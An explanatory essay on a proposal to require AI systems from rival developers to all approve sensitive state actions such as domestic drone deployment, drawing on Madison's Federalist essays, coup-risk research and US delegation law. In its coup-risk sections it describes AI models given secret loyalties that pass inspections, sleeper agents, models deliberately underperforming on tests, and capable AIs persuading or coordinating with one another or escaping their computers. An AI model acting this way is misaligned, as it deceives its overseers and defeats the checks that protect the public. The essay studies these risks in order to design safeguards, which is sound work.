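# Requiring AI Systems from Rival Developers to Agree Before Sensitive State Actions

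## Madison's design and the proposal to copy it with AI

One proposal for limiting how governments use artificial intelligence would require approval from each of several AI systems, built and governed by different developers, before certain state actions could go ahead. It copies the design James Madison defended for the United States in 1788, in which separate bodies with their own interests check one another and none ranks above the others.

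Suppose a president orders armed drones and ground robots into a city full of protesters. The machines accept the order only if three AI systems, each trained by a different competing company, approve it. Each system receives the order, the law the president relies on, and the reports from the city. Two approve, but the third refuses because it finds that the law allows armed force against a rebellion and that the reports show no rebellion, so the machines stay in their depots.

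The order is an example of a *sensitive state action*, a government act that could help someone seize or abuse power. Other examples are mass surveillance and detention without trial. The three systems form a *panel*, and under the *agreement rule*, an action goes ahead only if every system on the panel approves it.

A government can also keep several systems to avoid depending on any one of them. Under this arrangement, *substitution*, officials who are refused by one system can give the order to another, and they need only one to comply. The Pentagon's list of eight AI suppliers, which it presented as a guard against "AI vendor lock" according to an analysis from Fudan University, makes substitution easier. The same three systems could be used under either arrangement, but a single refusal blocks the action under the agreement rule, while all three must refuse to block it under substitution.

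Now suppose that the president's chief of staff holds a code that releases the machines whatever the panel decides, and that no court or legislature can restrain the chief of staff. The panel can then only advise. A person or body that can overrule every check, and that nothing else checks, is an *apex*. Philosophers in the republican tradition would object to the code even if nobody ever used it. They hold that people are free only when nobody has uncontrolled power over them, and they call this freedom *non-domination*. The residents of a city that one official could occupy at will lack it even if the official never does so.

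### Why Madison distrusted written limits

Madison set out the design in newspaper essays that he, Alexander Hamilton and John Jay published under the name "Publius" to urge ratification of the US Constitution. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison answered the complaint that the proposed Constitution let the branches of government meddle in one another's work. He agreed with the principle behind the complaint. He wrote that putting all legislative, executive and judicial power in the same hands is "the very definition of tyranny", whether those hands are few or many and whether or not voters chose them.

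But Madison denied that the separation of powers forbids one branch from having any part in another's work. Montesquieu, the French jurist who was the standard authority on the subject, had taken Britain as his model of a free constitution, and the British king could veto a law although he could not make one alone. Madison read Montesquieu as ruling out only cases where those who hold the whole power of one branch also hold the whole power of another. No American state had kept the branches fully apart either. Of the arrangements in Madison's essay, New York's Council of Revision looks most like an AI panel. The governor, the chancellor and the judges of the supreme court sat on the council, which received every bill and had ten days to reject it or propose changes. The legislature could override the council with two thirds of each house.

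The essay quotes Montesquieu's stated reason, which is also the closest these texts come to the idea of non-domination. He argues that there is no liberty where one ruler both makes and executes the laws, because people may *fear* that the ruler will make tyrannical laws and execute them tyrannically, even if the ruler has done neither yet.

In *The Separation of Powers is a They, Not an It* (2025), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes the separation of powers from checks and balances, two ideas that these arguments tend to conflate. The first is a set of six prohibitions (the legislature may not judge, the executive may not legislate, and so on). The second, which is unrelated, gives one body a part in another's decisions. An AI panel would be a check, because whoever holds the power to deploy forces would keep it but would need the panel's consent to use it.

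Several states had tried to restrain each branch of government by writing down its powers in a constitution, and Madison's *The Federalist 48* (1788) calls the results "parchment barriers". Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but Thomas Jefferson, who had governed the state, reported that its legislature took over the others' work because judges and executive officers depended on it for their living and some of them for their posts. Jefferson was not reassured that 173 legislators shared the power, since 173 despots would oppress as surely as one. In Pennsylvania, an official inquiry of 1783 and 1784 found that the legislature had violated jury trial, changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed, and usurped executive powers. Madison therefore held that no branch should have, even indirectly, an "overruling influence" over the others, which rules out an apex.

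Near the end of the same essay, Madison discusses Pennsylvania's executive, which was a council of many members. He thought the council was more willing to break the rules than a single governor would have been, because no member answered personally for its actions and each drew confidence from the others' example. An AI panel might have the same problem if each system sees the others' votes before casting its own.

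*The Federalist 51* (1788) sets out Madison's design (Hamilton also claimed authorship, but the internal evidence favours Madison). Each department needs "a will of its own", so its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others and depend on them as little as possible for their pay. Madison's "great security" is to give those who run each department both the constitutional means and the personal motives to resist encroachment. A senator who enjoys being powerful will defend the Senate's powers because his own importance depends on them, and whether he is a good man hardly matters. In Madison's words, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition", so that rival interests make up for the lack of better motives.

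An alternative is to put a wise guardian above all the departments. Madison considered something similar, a power independent of the whole society, as in hereditary monarchies. He thought it a precarious protection because such a power might side with an unjust majority as easily as with its victims, and might turn on both.

### Two bodies, unlike each other

The passage closest to the AI proposal is in *The Federalist 62* (1788), another essay that Hamilton also claimed but scholars generally attribute to Madison. It is about the Senate and why a legislature that already has a house of representatives should need a second chamber.

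The first answer concerns betrayal by people in government who forget whom they serve. The ambition or corruption of a single chamber would be enough for a usurpation, but a second chamber means the plotters need "the concurrence of two distinct bodies", which Madison wrote doubles the security of the people. He thought this too obvious to dwell on and added only one remark, on which nearly everything in the AI case depends: the improbability of a sinister combination will be "in proportion to the dissimilarity in the genius of the two bodies" ("genius" here means character).

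Some invented numbers show why the remark matters. Suppose a corrupt faction captures any given chamber in one year out of ten. If the captures of two chambers are independent, both are in corrupt hands in one year out of a hundred, so the second chamber cuts the risk tenfold. If the chambers are so alike that whatever captures one captures the other, both are still in corrupt hands in one year out of ten, and the second chamber adds no protection.

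The Constitution therefore deliberately made the Senate different from the House. Senators had to be at least thirty years old and have nine years of citizenship, compared with twenty-five and seven for representatives. State legislatures chose senators, while voters chose representatives. Every state had an equal voice in the Senate regardless of population, so a bill needed a majority of the people, through the House, and then a majority of the states, through the Senate. The Senate was also smaller, and its members served longer terms.

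Madison matched several of these differences to particular failings of the first chamber. Large single assemblies give way to sudden passions and follow factious leaders, so the body that corrects them should be small and firm. Men who leave private business for a short term in office make blunders out of ignorance, and most of the bad laws of the day, he thought, came from the heads of legislators rather than their hearts. Each election replaced about half of the representatives and changed policy with them, so some part of the government had to stay put. A second opinion was useful to him because it would come from people who were likely to go wrong in other ways. (The last point sits awkwardly with AI, since developers replace their models far more often than the states replaced their senators.)

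Madison wanted the two bodies to differ only in ways compatible with "due harmony in all proper measures". Chambers so unlike that they could never agree would block good laws as well as bad ones. He admitted that this complicated check might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial", but defended it because he thought the America of his day had too much lawmaking and too little caution. An extra check is worth having where wrongful action does more harm than wrongful delay. That is more likely to be true of sending armed robots into a city than of passing a budget, which is one reason to limit an agreement rule to sensitive state actions. The case for the check is weaker when the city faces a real armed attack.

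Sunstein restates the argument for modern government using criminal law as an example. Congress can make something a crime, but it cannot prosecute anyone. A second body, with its own incentives and traditions, must decide separately whether to prosecute, and citizens are protected because both must agree. He then notes that the argument rests on assumptions about the second body. If it is lazy, corrupt or under the sway of a well-organised private group, it may leave good laws unenforced and do more harm than it prevents. On this view, whether two layers protect liberty depends on how the second is likely to behave. For an AI panel, that depends on the particular systems and the companies behind them.

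### The conditions for an AI panel

Together, the essays yield four conditions, though Madison did not number them. He was writing about human officeholders, so each condition needs some adapting to apply to AI systems.

The first is **separate control**, which for Madison was a matter of appointment and pay. Whoever trains an AI system in effect appoints it, and whoever can retrain it can dismiss it, so no person or company may have either power over two members of the panel. The president in the example must also not be able to pick the three systems or drop one that refuses. Madison did let the other branches choose judges, because he thought permanent tenure soon destroys any sense of dependence on those who appointed them. A seat on the panel that the government could not take away for a fixed period might have a similar effect. Pay is a harder problem. No. 51 treats financial dependence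 as fatal to independence, yet in No. 62 Madison reassured the large states that their "power over the supplies" would always let them defeat unreasonable obstruction by the small ones. The same financial power that can overcome unreasonable obstruction can also undermine independence, and a developer that lives on government contracts is exposed to it.

Federalist No. 62 adds the condition that the bodies checking each other be truly dissimilar. Having different developers does not show that AI systems meet this condition. The systems have to differ in whatever makes a system approve what it should refuse. They also have to be alike enough to approve lawful orders together, or the panel will block everything and officials will look for a way around it.

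The third condition is the **power to block**. In the example, the machines check for three approvals and do not carry out an order without them. A statute that only told officials to consult three AI systems before deploying would be a "parchment barrier", a written limit with nothing to enforce it. The agreement rule goes further than Madison did, because it gives every system on the panel an absolute veto. Madison doubted that the president should have one, since he might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. The Constitution instead gave the president a veto that two thirds of each chamber can override. Leaving out an override avoids placing a single authority above the panel, but the problem that worried Madison remains. If an override is added, the rule must specify who holds it.

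The remaining requirement is a **motive to use the power**, and the AI version is weakest here. Madison's official resists because he would otherwise lose something. An AI system holds no office that it would mind losing, at least none that anyone has designed it to mind losing. Developers can instead train it to resist. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company's Claude models should behave, tells the model to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, even if Anthropic makes the request. A legal commentary, *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, observes that people likewise think the conscience of soldiers, doctors and pharmacists is worth respecting, even when it gets in an institution's way.

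Conscience, though, is one of the "better motives" that Madison built his system to do without. If the training works, the panel has a more reliable motive than ambition. If the training fails, or someone with access to it makes it fail, the AI systems have no self-interest that would lead them to check one another. The rivalry between the companies may not supply that motive either, because they compete for customers and the government is a customer. A firm whose system refuses an order may lose business to a firm whose system complies, which is close to the reverse of the incentive Madison describes in No. 51. Because the compliant rival could not carry out the order alone, an agreement rule would reduce this problem but not remove it.

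### Why the question arises now

Constitutions have never had to rely on formal checks alone. As Anthropic explains in its constitution for Claude, people who tried to seize power illegitimately have needed soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies and citizens to comply, and the attempt failed when enough of them refused. AI systems that did their work would make those people unnecessary. Anthropic wants Claude to see itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts used to require.

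During South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, several military commanders refused orders. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* (2026), by the research group Forethought, says this probably averted something worse. As AI replaces officers and civil servants, nobody will be left to refuse an unlawful order or delay carrying it out. Forethought adds that AI developers are badly placed to intervene from outside, because government contracts often forbid them to keep any data on how officials use their systems. If that is right, a refusal has to come from within the system that receives the order.

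The law professor Alan Rozenshtein, in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), describes the same loss in civilian government. An American president nominally commands nearly three million employees, who can stall, misread guidance or quietly resist. Rozenshtein argues that this has limited presidents more than constitutional doctrine has. Software can remove that limit. An AI system that has learned a president's preferences from speeches and orders could check every memo in every agency against them. Parts of this are already in use. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency ran federal employees' replies to a mass email through Meta's Llama 2 model, and because anyone can download Llama 2, Meta had no way to refuse. Rozenshtein suggests that the friction in a bureaucracy may have been "a feature, not a bug". An agreement rule would deliberately restore some of that friction at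 a few chosen points.

The hope that many AIs could check one another is older than these worries about officials. According to Bayesian Investor's post *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022), the Foresight Institute book *Gaming the Future* predicted that a variety of AIs would reproduce the checks and balances of the US Constitution. The post also reports an objection from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that several powerful AIs with different goals might cooperate so well that, to the humans beneath them, they would amount to a single unchecked government. More recently, *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) has extended the separation of powers to AI as a power that itself needs checking. Its suggestions include expiry dates for any authority AI systems hold over decisions, and a ban on AI systems deciding matters such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. An AI panel with a permanent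 veto over detention would fit poorly with both suggestions.

No government is known to have adopted such a panel. In the United States, the rules for autonomous weapons rest on a Defense Department directive that the department could rescind at any time. Forethought mentions "multi-party authorization schemes" for such weapons only in a list of ideas it would like more people to think through.

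## The case for requiring rival systems to agree

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the fullest argument for spreading military AI across rival developers in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They want several developers to supply the AI for a country's military systems, and they suggest that several people should have to approve orders to large groups of autonomous weapons. Requiring rival systems to agree combines these two ideas by having the AI systems do the approving, though the paper doesn't propose giving a panel of AI systems a veto.

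### What a plotter no longer needs

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with just a few battalions. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how so few soldiers can be enough. Plotters have to convince each officer that the other officers have already joined them. They take a radio station and announce that they have won, and officers who hear nobody object conclude that they would be resisting alone. This tactic rarely gets started in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

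The trick is unnecessary if the robots already obey one person. Forethought describes how a military might end up with such robots without anyone planning a coup. In a crisis, the military buys robots in a hurry, and the head of state, who is also commander-in-chief, asks that they follow his orders. The developer trains them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which takes priority. Davidson thinks current US law might allow robots that simply obey the president. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn’t know that yet* (2026), the president told the Pentagon in a June 2026 memorandum to make its advanced AI steerable and controllable, and to rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days so that AI follows the chain of command. This protects the public from a rogue machine or a rogue officer, but not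 from the president.

A person with access to an AI system's training could give it a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve that person's interests. This would let someone outside the chain of command take over. Forethought worries most about the heads of AI companies. A chief executive who has replaced the research staff with obedient AI systems could tell them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal. That generation would build the same loyalty into its successors, and one of those might eventually design the control software for the army's drones. By the time military inspectors tested the drones, the loyalty would be several generations old and the systems carrying it would be working to pass the tests.

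Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them, although in 2025 Forethought still considered such deception basic and easy to discover. Davidson also thinks a disloyal model might not manage to make all of an army's systems secretly controllable, because an army uses hundreds of different systems that interact in complicated ways. He puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 per cent, but calls the figure "very made up".

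The danger grows with the power of the AI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligent system strong enough to give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals would also give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, probably too much for democratic checks and balances to contain. If only the executive has such a system, courts and legislatures have no comparable tool for checking the executive. *Liberty by Design*, a book-length argument for upgrading democratic institutions, holds that new laws will fail against an executive that relies on superintelligence unless the overseers use AI as well.

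Proponents also dispute that a democracy must centralise its AI to compete with China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us* (2026) argues that the United States cannot beat China at centralisation, and that plurality is the one thing an authoritarian rival cannot copy without losing control.

### Why several contractors are not enough

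A defence ministry that buys its drones from five manufacturers still depends on a single AI developer if all five used that developer's AI to design them. A secret loyalty or a security flaw in that AI could end up in every drone the ministry owns. Forethought therefore wants several independent AI projects, meaning organisations that train their own advanced models, to supply the systems that design and pilot military machines.

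*War Claude*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, similarly recommends that the military use multiple AIs, with none close to controlling half of the forces. It calls for at least one to be an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) and at least one to be built inside the military.

Half is far too high a limit if Davidson is right. He told AXRP that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of the systems to be secretly loyal, as long as the other 90 per cent default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Suppose 100 robots in an army of 1,000 are loyal to the plotter. The 900 honest robots correctly refuse to take part and stay in their depots, as their designers intended, but the coup still succeeds because nothing stops the other 100 from surrounding the parliament.

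This seems to me-

 the strongest reason for requiring agreement as well as diversity. In a divided army, the inaction of the honest machines helps the plotter. Under the agreement rule the 100 disloyal robots cannot leave their depots until the other developers' systems approve, so a refusal stops them.

A more general version of the idea has circulated on AI safety forums, in which independently trained systems of comparable ability would watch one another, and any significant action would need agreement among several of them. No system would have to be perfectly trustworthy, as long as they did not all fail on the same case.

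### How a vote would work

If a president orders armed drones and ground robots into a city full of protesters, some mechanism has to send that order to the panel, and the president's staff can't be left to decide whether it qualifies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a suitable mechanism for government departments. A registry records what each AI agent may do, and a "legal interlock" refers any act that a statute reserves for a particular officer to that officer before the agent acts. A panel would need the same interlock, but with orders referred to three AI systems instead of an officer.

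Officials could try to stay under the threshold by moving forty robots from each of ten depots and calling each move a routine transfer. The interlock therefore has to count the total number of machines that arrive in the city over several days. It also has to count them by what they can do, since Forethought points out that general-purpose robots can quickly become a military force.

Each system then receives the same file, with the order, the law the president relies on and the original reports from the city. The systems need the original reports because a staff summary could leave out the one saying that the crowd is unarmed. Staff put the file on record before any system reads it. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for separating powers among AI agents, has a similar compulsory step, which creates the audit trail before evaluation begins so that nobody can fabricate it later. The city's mayor,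 or someone else with a reason to contest the order, should be able to add to the file. Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems, and these are harder to sustain when an opponent can answer them.

The panel's question is a narrow one: does this law permit this act on these facts? Sometimes the law is unclear, and Forethought finds fault with each of the obvious ways to handle that:

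- If a system follows what the drafter meant, the drafter gains far too much power.
- If it defers to an appointed committee, the committee could stage the coup.
- If it reads the text for itself, a clever lawyer may find a loophole.

Three developers who chose different methods would give the panel some protection, since a loophole that defeats a system that applies the literal text may not defeat one that predicts how a court would rule. Different methods would also produce more split votes on lawful orders.

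Before the vote, technicians check that each model is the one its developer submitted. Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of a model's parameters straight after training and keeping copies in several safe places, to make any later tampering detectable. The three systems run on separate computers and record their reasons, and nobody opens the votes until all three have been cast.

The president should be able to submit a file for a vote only once unless there are new facts, because language models are partly random and can give different answers on the same file. If a system wrongly approves an order in one run out of twenty, an official who can resubmit the file freely has a 64 per cent chance of getting that system's approval within twenty attempts.

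If the systems disagree, the machines stay where they are. The same applies if a system doesn't respond, because otherwise an official could get approval by cutting the power to the system most likely to refuse. The president can still send human police and soldiers, who are outside the rule. Forethought tentatively suggests a strict limit that would be compatible with this rule. Fully autonomous weapons could operate at home only against foreign invaders or other AI systems, and the human army would deal with any insurrection by humans. A false refusal (refusing an action the system should have approved) would then delay the response, but the city would keep the defenders it has now. It is harder to decide who, if anyone, may overrule the panel.

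Finally, the machines need a physical restraint, such as a lock that opens only with three valid digital signatures, one from each system. The signatures would authorize particular machines in one city until a stated hour, when the lock would close again. Forethought wants autonomous weapons to have hard-coded off-switches that don't depend on what a neural network has learned. The lock should be similarly simple, because a secretly loyal robot cannot be trusted to check its own permission. Anyone who can replace the lock can bypass the panel, so no technician should be able to replace it alone. A record of each vote could go to a court or a legislative committee, in line with the comprehensive logs and automatic alerts that Forethought recommended in its 2026 policy ideas.

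Such a lock works better for drones than for detention. For mass surveillance, it could control the keys to an encrypted database. It can't stop a prison guard from locking a cell by hand, but the government then depends again on guards, who can refuse.

### A corrupt supplier and an abusive official

The panel is meant to guard against two dangers, which it handles differently. In the first, the head of an AI company has planted a secret loyalty in the company's model, which then gives a *false approval* (it approves an action it should have refused). The other two models don't share the loyalty, so they refuse and the action is blocked. The government could be a victim of the planted loyalty, so it has good reason to welcome the refusals.

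But the same rule gives the corrupt supplier a veto. Suppose its robots have seized the parliament and the government wants to send its own drones against them. Because this is a use of force at home, the order goes to the panel, and the supplier's model refuses. Legislators would have to choose between two remedies, each with a risk. Forethought's exception for action against other AI systems would solve this case, but a president could abuse it by claiming that protesters had robots. The law could instead bar a developer's model from votes about that developer's machines, much as a judge steps aside from a case involving a relative, but then someone could remove an honest model by making a false accusation.

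When the threat is an abusive official, all three models may be honest. The official needs all three to approve an order they should refuse, and tries to get this by choosing the facts they see, stretching the law, splitting the order into parts or asking again. Using different developers helps less here because every model reads the same file. The interlock, the mayor's evidence and the lock provide more of the protection, and it matters more that the developers are independent of the government than of one another.

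The mixed set in *War Claude* includes a model built inside the military, which guards against a corrupt company but not against an official who commands the military's laboratory. It also includes an open-weight model, whose developer cannot secretly alter the government's copy, though the government can retrain that copy itself. Under an agreement rule, a seat that the official controls should not be counted as an independent check, but it does little harm as long as the other seats are sound, because their approval is still necessary.

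### Whether developers would want to refuse

Madison wanted each official to have a personal motive for resisting the others. Rival developers have such a motive when the danger is a corrupt supplier. A company that proved a competitor's model was secretly loyal to its chief executive could expect to win the competitor's customers. It would also protect itself, because a competitor that seized the state could close it down.

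Proving that a rival's system has a secret loyalty would be difficult. Forethought says that auditors need access to a model's internals and training data to search for secret loyalties, and companies do not give competitors that access. A company could also profit from falsely accusing a rival. Both problems are reasons to have independent auditors decide whether a rival's suspicions are justified.

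When an official is abusive, commercial motives mostly push developers to comply, because the state is a customer. Davidson told AXRP that a few competing companies could be in quite a weak position if the executive demanded models without guardrails. In the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the company's chief executive writes that the Pentagon said it would contract only with companies that accepted "any lawful use", and threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems for keeping two safeguards. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026), the Pentagon had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which it could use even if every large company refused. The analysis from Fudan University concludes more generally that buying from many suppliers at once weakens each one's ability to enforce its own usage policy.

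All of this describes substitution, where the government needs only one willing supplier. If the rival systems on a panel must agree, punishing a developer for refusing is pointless unless the government can then give its seat to a more compliant company. Developers would therefore need fixed terms and pay that did not depend on their votes. A secret ballot might also help, since officials who learn only that the panel refused cannot tell which company to punish. But secrecy would also reduce accountability, and Madison thought Pennsylvania's executive council behaved badly because no member answered personally for its decisions. Publishing the votes after the developers' terms had ended might preserve some accountability and some protection from retaliation.

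Refusing can also be good for business. *War Claude* argues that the Pentagon's attack advertised Anthropic as having the best AI and the most integrity, and cites prediction-market odds that implied almost no net harm to the company. That judgement came within days of the dispute, and it would apply only to a company with many customers outside government.

### Unequal systems

Forethought hopes that rival systems could monitor one another, provided the projects behind them have similar capabilities. If one project has a large lead, it will know how to hide a loyalty from the others, and its models may produce plans the others cannot follow. The problem extends beyond AI panels. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed, without stating it, that those who govern and those they govern have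 comparable minds.

Forethought expects fewer leading projects as training costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research for whoever automates it first, and as governments consider merging projects for security. A single project might reduce other risks, for example by making it harder for foreign spies to steal models. Davidson thinks a carefully designed single project could even lower the risk of a coup compared with today's weak safeguards, but he expects several regulated projects to lower it further.

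A developer may also have a lead that outsiders can't see, because companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and a secretly loyal model could deliberately underperform on tests. So even if the three models on a panel perform equally well, their developers may not be equally advanced. The whole panel would also be at a disadvantage if the president's staff wrote their submission with a stronger AI than any of its members. Forethought's general remedy is to give auditors, legislators and other trusted people the same access to powerful AI that the head of state has, which in this case would include whoever argues against the order.

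A reader who replied to *War Claude* thought a mixed set of military AIs would be no safer than ChatGPT alone, because hackers would attack the weakest system and the most capable one would probably persuade the others to join it in a coup. Both objections are serious for an army divided among several AIs, where hackers who capture a system also gain control of its weapons. On a panel, hackers who capture the weakest member gain one of the three required approvals. They also gain a veto, which a foreign enemy might find useful, so the weakest member still needs good security.

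Persuasion is harder to rule out. Keeping the models on separate computers and their votes sealed also prevents them from persuading one another directly. But the most capable model could still influence the others through the file if it had written the intelligence reports or the software that produced them. A model on the panel should therefore do no other work for the department that brings the order. Even then, models that can predict one another's behaviour might coordinate without exchanging messages. An AI system that escaped its computer could also copy itself, whereas human conspirators have to recruit allies, which takes time and leaves witnesses. The separation has to be built into the hardware and the networks, because an instruction not to communicate would bind only models already inclined to obey it.

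## The case for leaving the veto with elected bodies and courts

A panel that works as intended will sometimes stop an elected president from doing something the president believes is lawful. Voters did not choose the companies behind the three models and cannot vote them out. Critics conclude that only people who answer to the public should be able to veto what a government does.

### Private firms and an elected government

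In *A retired general's warning*, the retired US Army general Robert Dees (2026) objects that the Pentagon rents its AI from companies that keep control of how they train and develop it. He argues that this gives a few "unaccountable private firms effective veto power" over how the country uses the technology, and that elected officials and accountable military leaders should set the limits instead. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive much the same, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). He later accused the company of wanting "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", as quoted in The Daily Wire's *Pentagon Moves To Blacklist AI Company In Escalating National Security Clash*.

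Dees objected to ordinary usage policies. An agreement rule would go further by giving the firms a legal veto. Some of his argument doesn't apply to such a rule, because he mainly fears that outside approval will slow American forces in a contest with China, and the rule would cover only sensitive state actions. His remedy would also suit an abusive president, since he wants models that the government can deploy "without external constraint". But his constitutional complaint applies fully to the panel.

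The panel gives developers a power that should trouble anyone who supports it for the sake of non-domination. Suppose armed militants surround a courthouse, and the government needs approval from three developers' AI systems to send its drones. The chief executive of one developer can have its model retrained overnight. Officials who know this may hesitate to bring an antitrust case against the company, even if nobody there has ever threatened to block anything. The company then has uncontrolled power over the government, and through it over the people in the courthouse.

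A larger panel has more vetoes that could be abused. If each developer had a 5 per cent chance of abusing its veto in a given year, independently of the others, at least one abuse would occur in about 14 per cent of years with a panel of three and about 40 per cent with a panel of ten. Adding a developer makes a false approval less likely, but it also gives one more company the power to obstruct.

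If a public custodian held the stored copies that guard against tampering, companies would also lose much of this leverage. A company could not change its model's vote in the middle of an antitrust case, and could influence the vote only through training finished months earlier. Its position would be closer to that of a firm that makes breath-testing devices for the police. A flaw or trick in the device can still decide a case, but the manufacturer cannot choose which case.

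Goodwin and Salem (2026), in *Can Government of and by API Still Be Government 'for the People'?*, reach a conclusion close to Dees's from the opposite direction. Writing for a progressive think tank, they don't want the Pentagon to use fully autonomous weapons, but they worry that one company's resolve, rather than a law, prevented it. They also argue that AI moves policy into procurement. As software makes more of the decisions, policy depends on how officials configure it, and they settle that in contracts, without the public notice and comment that a federal regulation normally requires. Choosing the models for a panel would be a very consequential procurement decision of this kind. A statute creating a panel would address their first worry, but it would address the second only if the choice of models also went through a public process.

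Accountability for mistakes is another reason to leave the veto with elected bodies and courts. *The Digital Gorilla* argues that AI systems get their legitimacy only from the people who delegate decisions to them, and that a system cannot repair its standing after a failure by explaining itself or promising reform. In 2020 the British government used an algorithm to grade students whose exams it had cancelled, and the algorithm marked down students from disadvantaged schools. Ministers could not defend the results and went back to teachers' assessments. The public got its remedy because it could put pressure on ministers who had the power to reverse the decision, and no minister would have that power over a panel whose refusal is final.

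Federal judges are unelected too, and they regularly block presidents. They differ from the AI panel because a president nominates them and the Senate confirms them in public, they publish their reasons, and a higher court can correct them. A panel could also have public appointments and publish its reasons, but an appeals process is harder to copy because whoever hears the appeal has authority over the panel.

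Supporters can answer that a veto is a much smaller power than a command, because a company that controls one seat cannot send any robots and can at worst leave the job to human police and soldiers. That is a good answer if there are enough of them. A state that had replaced nine tenths of its police with machines would have few people left to send, and a firm that could withhold the machines could then demand a lot in return for releasing them.

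They can also point out that Congress would create the panel by statute and could repeal it, so the firms' power would not be uncontrolled. This is true over years, but repeal would come too late for the people in the courthouse. The possibility of repeal also makes the panel vulnerable. Repeal needs either the president's signature or two thirds of both chambers, and a president who has just lost a panel vote would readily sign. Bare majorities of loyal legislators could then be enough to remove the check, although the Senate's filibuster, while it lasts, raises the number needed. An easily repealed panel is more democratic but gives little protection from a president whose party controls Congress.

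### What the Supreme Court allows

American law already limits how far the government may hand public power to private bodies. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Carter v. Carter Coal Co* (1936). Congress had allowed the producers of more than two thirds of the nation's coal, together with more than half of its miners, to fix maximum working hours for the whole industry. A punitive tax pushed the remaining producers into the scheme. The Court struck it down and called it "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The people who received the power were not officials, whom the law presumes to be disinterested. They were private persons, and their interests often conflicted with those of the businesses they would regulate. (Much of the rest of the decision depended on a narrow view of Congress's power over commerce, which the Court soon abandoned.)

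Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a private body may still advise a government agency that makes the final decision. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) charges telecoms carriers a share of their revenue to subsidise service for poor and rural customers, and a private non-profit company estimates each quarter how much money the subsidies will need. The challengers argued that the company in effect set the charge, because the commission nearly always accepted its figures. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that a private body may make recommendations as long as they have no effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". She relied on *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), in which the Court upheld a rewritten coal law that had boards of coal companies propose minimum prices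 and let a government agency approve, reject or change them.

An advisory panel would pass this test easily. An agency could run the three models, read their votes and then decide for itself. But the agency would probably belong to the executive branch, so the president's subordinate would have the last word on the president's order. Congress could try to protect the head of the agency from dismissal, but its power to do that is also limited. In her opinion, Kagan mentions an earlier case in which the Court struck down a statute that put two layers of protection between an officer and the president. In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) ask how oversight bodies can stay independent of the president while the Court is moving towards the view that the president controls the whole executive branch. An advisory panel is therefore the safest version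 in court, but it also restrains the president least.

An advisory panel would still have some use. It does not matter to the Court how often an official follows private advice, so a statute could require the official to publish the panel's votes and explain any departure from them. Publicly overruling three refusals would be lawful but politically damaging.

A panel that can only block is a harder case, and neither decision settles whether it would be constitutional. In its favour, the coal producers in *Carter Coal* could impose duties on unwilling competitors, whereas the panel imposes no duties on anyone and restrains only the government. The panel also has nothing to vote on until the president decides to send the drones. Against it, Kagan's reasoning in *Consumers' Research* depends on the agency having final authority throughout, and the panel's refusal takes effect without any official's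 consent. She wrote that a law goes too far when it lets private entities govern, so a court would have to decide whether blocking a government action counts as governing.

The defenders' best precedent is probably *Currin v. Wallace*, a 1939 Supreme Court case about tobacco. Congress had allowed the agriculture secretary to impose federal inspection on a tobacco market only if two thirds of the growers who voted agreed. The Court upheld the law, even though it let growers block a federal regulation, because Congress had written the rule and merely set a condition for applying it. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes, who wrote the opinion, had rejected a similar defence three years earlier in his separate opinion in *Carter Coal*. That defence held that the coal producers' agreement was just an "event" that brought a law into force, and Hughes warned that if any private agreement could count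 as an event, Congress could give anyone the power to make law. A blocking panel is more like the tobacco growers, who could only accept or decline a rule that Congress had written, than the coal producers, who wrote the rules themselves.

The match is imperfect because growers were voting on a regulation of their own sales, while AI developers would be voting on the defence of a city in which they may have no stake. Developers might also have a commercial interest in the outcome. If one developer's model votes on whether the government may deploy drones that run on a rival's software, that developer gains power over a competitor's business, which the Court in 1936 singled out as especially objectionable. The rule that a model must not judge its own developer's machines would not prevent this, so the law might have to exclude companies that sell military AI from the panel. The Court has also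 been hostile to private vetoes that follow no standard. In 1928, in a case that the coal opinion cites, it struck down a Seattle ordinance that let neighbours block a home for the elderly poor for any reason.

A blocking panel would have a reasonable chance in court if Congress limited it to a narrow legal question, a public body ran frozen copies of the models, and no developer had a commercial interest in the vote. If companies could adjust their models between votes, or refuse orders based on their own policies, *Carter Coal* would be a serious obstacle.

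### Approval by Congress in advance

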